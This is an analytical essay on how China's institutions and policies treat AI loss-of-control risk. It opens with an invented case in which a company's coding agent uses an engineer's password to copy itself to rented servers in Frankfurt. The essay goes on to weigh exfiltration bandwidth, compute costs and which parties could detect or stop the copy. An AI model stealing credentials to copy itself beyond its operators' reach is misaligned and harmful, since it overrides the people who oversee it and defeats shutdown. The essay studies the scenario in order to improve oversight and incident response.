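In an invented case, a company in Chengdu uses an unreleased model as an agent to speed up its own programming. Engineers keep interrupting the agent's longer jobs. To finish one job, the agent uses an engineer's password to copy itself to servers in Frankfurt that it has rented from an American cloud provider.

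Whether the company can stop an escaped agent depends largely on what the agent copies. An agent consists of a model and a much smaller program that gives the model its tasks and carries out its commands. If the agent copies only the program, the copy still has to send every request to the model in Chengdu, and the company can stop it by closing one account. If it also copies the model's weights, nothing the company does to its own machines will stop the copy. If the company had already published the weights, the agent could download them in Frankfurt from a public website without alerting the company in Chengdu.

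The transfer could go unnoticed. Sending a terabyte over 30 days takes about 3 megabits a second, less than many high-definition video streams use. Limiting how much data the servers that hold the weights can send out would help more here than adding another supervisor. At one gigabyte a day, the transfer would take nearly three years.

Running the copy is harder than moving it. The model would barely fit in the memory of eight chips with 141 gigabytes each. If renting all eight cost $25 an hour, the agent would need $600 a day. It would probably have to use somebody else's money, and people whose accounts are stolen tend to notice bills of that size.

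| Who | What they might notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's engineers | An odd upload, or gaps in the logs | Stop the original, cancel passwords, find the Frankfurt address |
| The Chinese telecoms carrier | Very little, unless the transfer is fast | Block the address |
| The CAC and the police | Probably nothing until the company reports it | Close the data centre, cut links, detain staff |
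| The Ministry of State Security | What looks like a theft of secrets | Question the engineer whose password the agent used |
| The American cloud provider | A strange new customer, or a disputed payment | Switch off the servers within minutes |
| The German and American governments | Probably nothing until somebody tells them | Press the provider to act |

The cloud provider could end the incident fastest, but it has almost no idea what is running on its servers. The AI company could tell the provider, but has reasons not to. Beijing could cut China's international links, which would interrupt any unfinished transfer of the system out of the country. But this would do enormous damage to trade, and it would not stop a copy already running in Frankfurt.

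Chinese investigators might also start with the wrong suspect. If an AI agent sent a terabyte of data abroad from an engineer's account, it would look like espionage by the engineer. The Ministry of State Security would have good reason to detain him, although he might be the person best able to explain what the agent had been doing.

Officials would then have to decide whether to warn foreigners. A warning would let the American provider switch off the servers, but it would also reveal that they held the weights of an unreleased Chinese model. Beijing has begun to treat such models as security assets. No Chinese agency has the main job of handling loss of control, so it is unclear who would make the decision, and the agent would keep running in the meantime.

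China's open models might help the investigators in Frankfurt. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open model, to analyse the July break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. So although an open model can make an escape easier, it can also help people clean up afterwards.

### What Chinese policy says about loss of control

For years, Chinese official documents have mentioned the danger that AI could escape human control. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms asking that AI always stay under human control. The Carnegie Endowment describes these norms as soft law from a single ministry that did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then took up the subject, and under its guidance the standards committee TC260 has published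 three versions of its safety framework.

| Version | How it treats loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown and breaking into real systems; an appendix on managing agents |

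In two years, the danger of AI escaping control has gone from a distant scenario to something engineers have partly seen. Version 3.0 also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack other systems, which could cause widespread incidents without warning. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but it also describes innovation and development as the first priority.

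The framework is only guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Because regulators can punish companies retroactively, companies have some reason to follow it. But while the framework gives them an idea of what officials might later hold against them, it gives no instructions for immediate action.

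Xi himself called for human control of AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI, discusses his speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. What he told the Politburo is not public.

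Emergency planning is closer to what the Chengdu case would require. By early 2025, high-level government plans for public safety and emergencies referred to AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the same organisation. A useful plan would have to specify who may order a company to shut down its servers at night and who calls a cloud provider in Frankfurt.

China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence pivotal but see substantial domestic challenges ahead. A network of experts can develop tests and talk to foreigners, but it cannot order anyone to shut down a server.

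Official concern about loss of control is also weaker than the frameworks might suggest. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might lead to loss of control, but ranked the risk as medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went much further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. This matters because officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership wants them to think. But the essay was about the difficulties of global AI governance, so it also supports China's case for a larger role in writing international rules. It also did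 not give any agency a budget or a duty to address these risks.

### Two readings of "safety"

Foreign analysts disagree about when Chinese policymakers became more concerned about large-scale AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, alongside the Party's unwavering focus on content. Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, dates the change later. He writes that until recently Chinese policymakers took large-scale risks less seriously than political and social ones such as deepfakes, partly because they do not expect revolutionary AI soon.

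Sceptics think that "safety" in Chinese documents mostly means political control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the translator's choice can make the same sentence seem to be about engineering or about policing. Alex Colville, in *China's Global AI Firewall*, written for the China Media Project, asks whether China can be trusted to lead on AI safety, though he also says that many frontier companies have abandoned the commitments they made at international summits. Chen Yixin's essay supports the sceptics' view because, as Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, it never mentions human extinction.

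Both sides could quote the Chinese researcher who told China Daily (2025) that the higher aim of version 2.0 was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. A sceptic will notice that he listed humankind last. But a government interested only in its own survival had no need to mention humankind, and the Party's survival depends on humankind's in any case.

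The way China enforces its AI rules supports the sceptics. A company cannot launch a chatbot that fails to give acceptable political answers, but it may ignore the guidance that warns about loss of control. Sheehan (2026) partly answers the sceptics in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He writes that regulators built their system of registration and testing to control information, but have since used it for companion chatbots and are starting to use it for agents. Sceptics can reply that the tests still mostly cover what a model writes, and that a model could pass all of them and still disable its shutdown script.

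Chan's comparison with climate change suggests how concern might turn into action. China long treated climate policy as a foreign demand that would slow its growth, and some Chinese commentators called it a Western conspiracy. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying what warming would do to China. In 2006 they reported that warming already threatened the food supply, and Chan sees this as part of the turning point.

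In 2007, a year after that report, President Hu Jintao was still saying that rich countries should cut emissions first. Chinese leaders could take climate change seriously at home while refusing binding international commitments, so their refusal to slow down AI is weak evidence that they dismiss its risks. The comparison gives less hope that they will later limit AI, because clean energy gave China an export industry and reduced its need for foreign oil, while limits on AI agents would mostly cost money.

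A binding rule requiring companies to test whether they can shut down their internal models would be good evidence against the sceptics, because complying would be expensive and would not help censorship. If officials keep adding political tests while leaving shutdown to voluntary guidance, the sceptics will look increasingly right.

### What outside oversight could use

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The analyst Lian Jye Su said in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News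 International, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

In the Chengdu case, the incident channel would be the most important part, provided it was used. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. She also objects that such a channel only works after the event, and would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to start talking regularly before they need to. Unofficial contacts already exist. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

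A useful warning could be short and reveal little. The company would need to pass on the address of the Frankfurt servers, the name on the account and a fingerprint of the copied file. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, so the provider could recognise the file without Beijing having to send it. Changing a single byte of the file changes the fingerprint, so the address matters more. Beijing would still have to trust the provider to delete the weights without studying them. But it also has a reason to want the channel to work, since the next American agent to escape might turn up on a Chinese server.

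Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading a human operator. He does not expect either side to believe the other's promises, but he argues that a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He would not loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, because a half-hearted concession would not produce careful work.

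Conversations with Chinese experts are a better guide to what they understand than to what they can get done. An engineer may know exactly why an AI agent needs a separate off switch but have no power to make a company install one.

Some parts of the Chinese system would help inspectors. The CAC already holds detailed files on public AI services, each naming a responsible employee, and large data centres are hard to hide. But foreign inspectors would depend on Chinese officials for access, and any engineer they interviewed would know that a candid answer could end his career. The regulator is not independent either. The CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, and its own data and technology centre took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). If the CAC discovered that a favoured company had lied about an escape, its superiors in the Party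 would decide whether to tell foreigners.

Inspection is hard in America too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not, even though both companies are in the same country.

Secrecy would do the most damage to learning from accidents. Chinese readers can follow foreign debates about AI safety fairly well. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, which draws on an analysis of more than 60 mainland media sources, found urgent and credible summaries of Western essays, but the coverage often avoided the Party's own control. Chinese engineers may therefore find it harder to read about an AI escape in Shenzhen than about one in California, especially if the official response was part of what went wrong.

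Open weights give outsiders the best evidence they can get without anyone's permission. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists results from the platform that the Beijing-based organisation uses to evaluate leading models. Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It is a good sign that a Chinese organisation published such an unflattering result. But the platform's findings provide little evidence about unreleased models, such as the one the agent in Chengdu ran on.

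Agreements would be more useful if each side could check the other's promises. Nobody can verify a promise to keep AI under human control, but the two governments could use drills to test a promise to answer the incident line within an hour. One government would put a harmless file on a rented server in the other's country, report it as an escaped model, and time how long the server stayed on.
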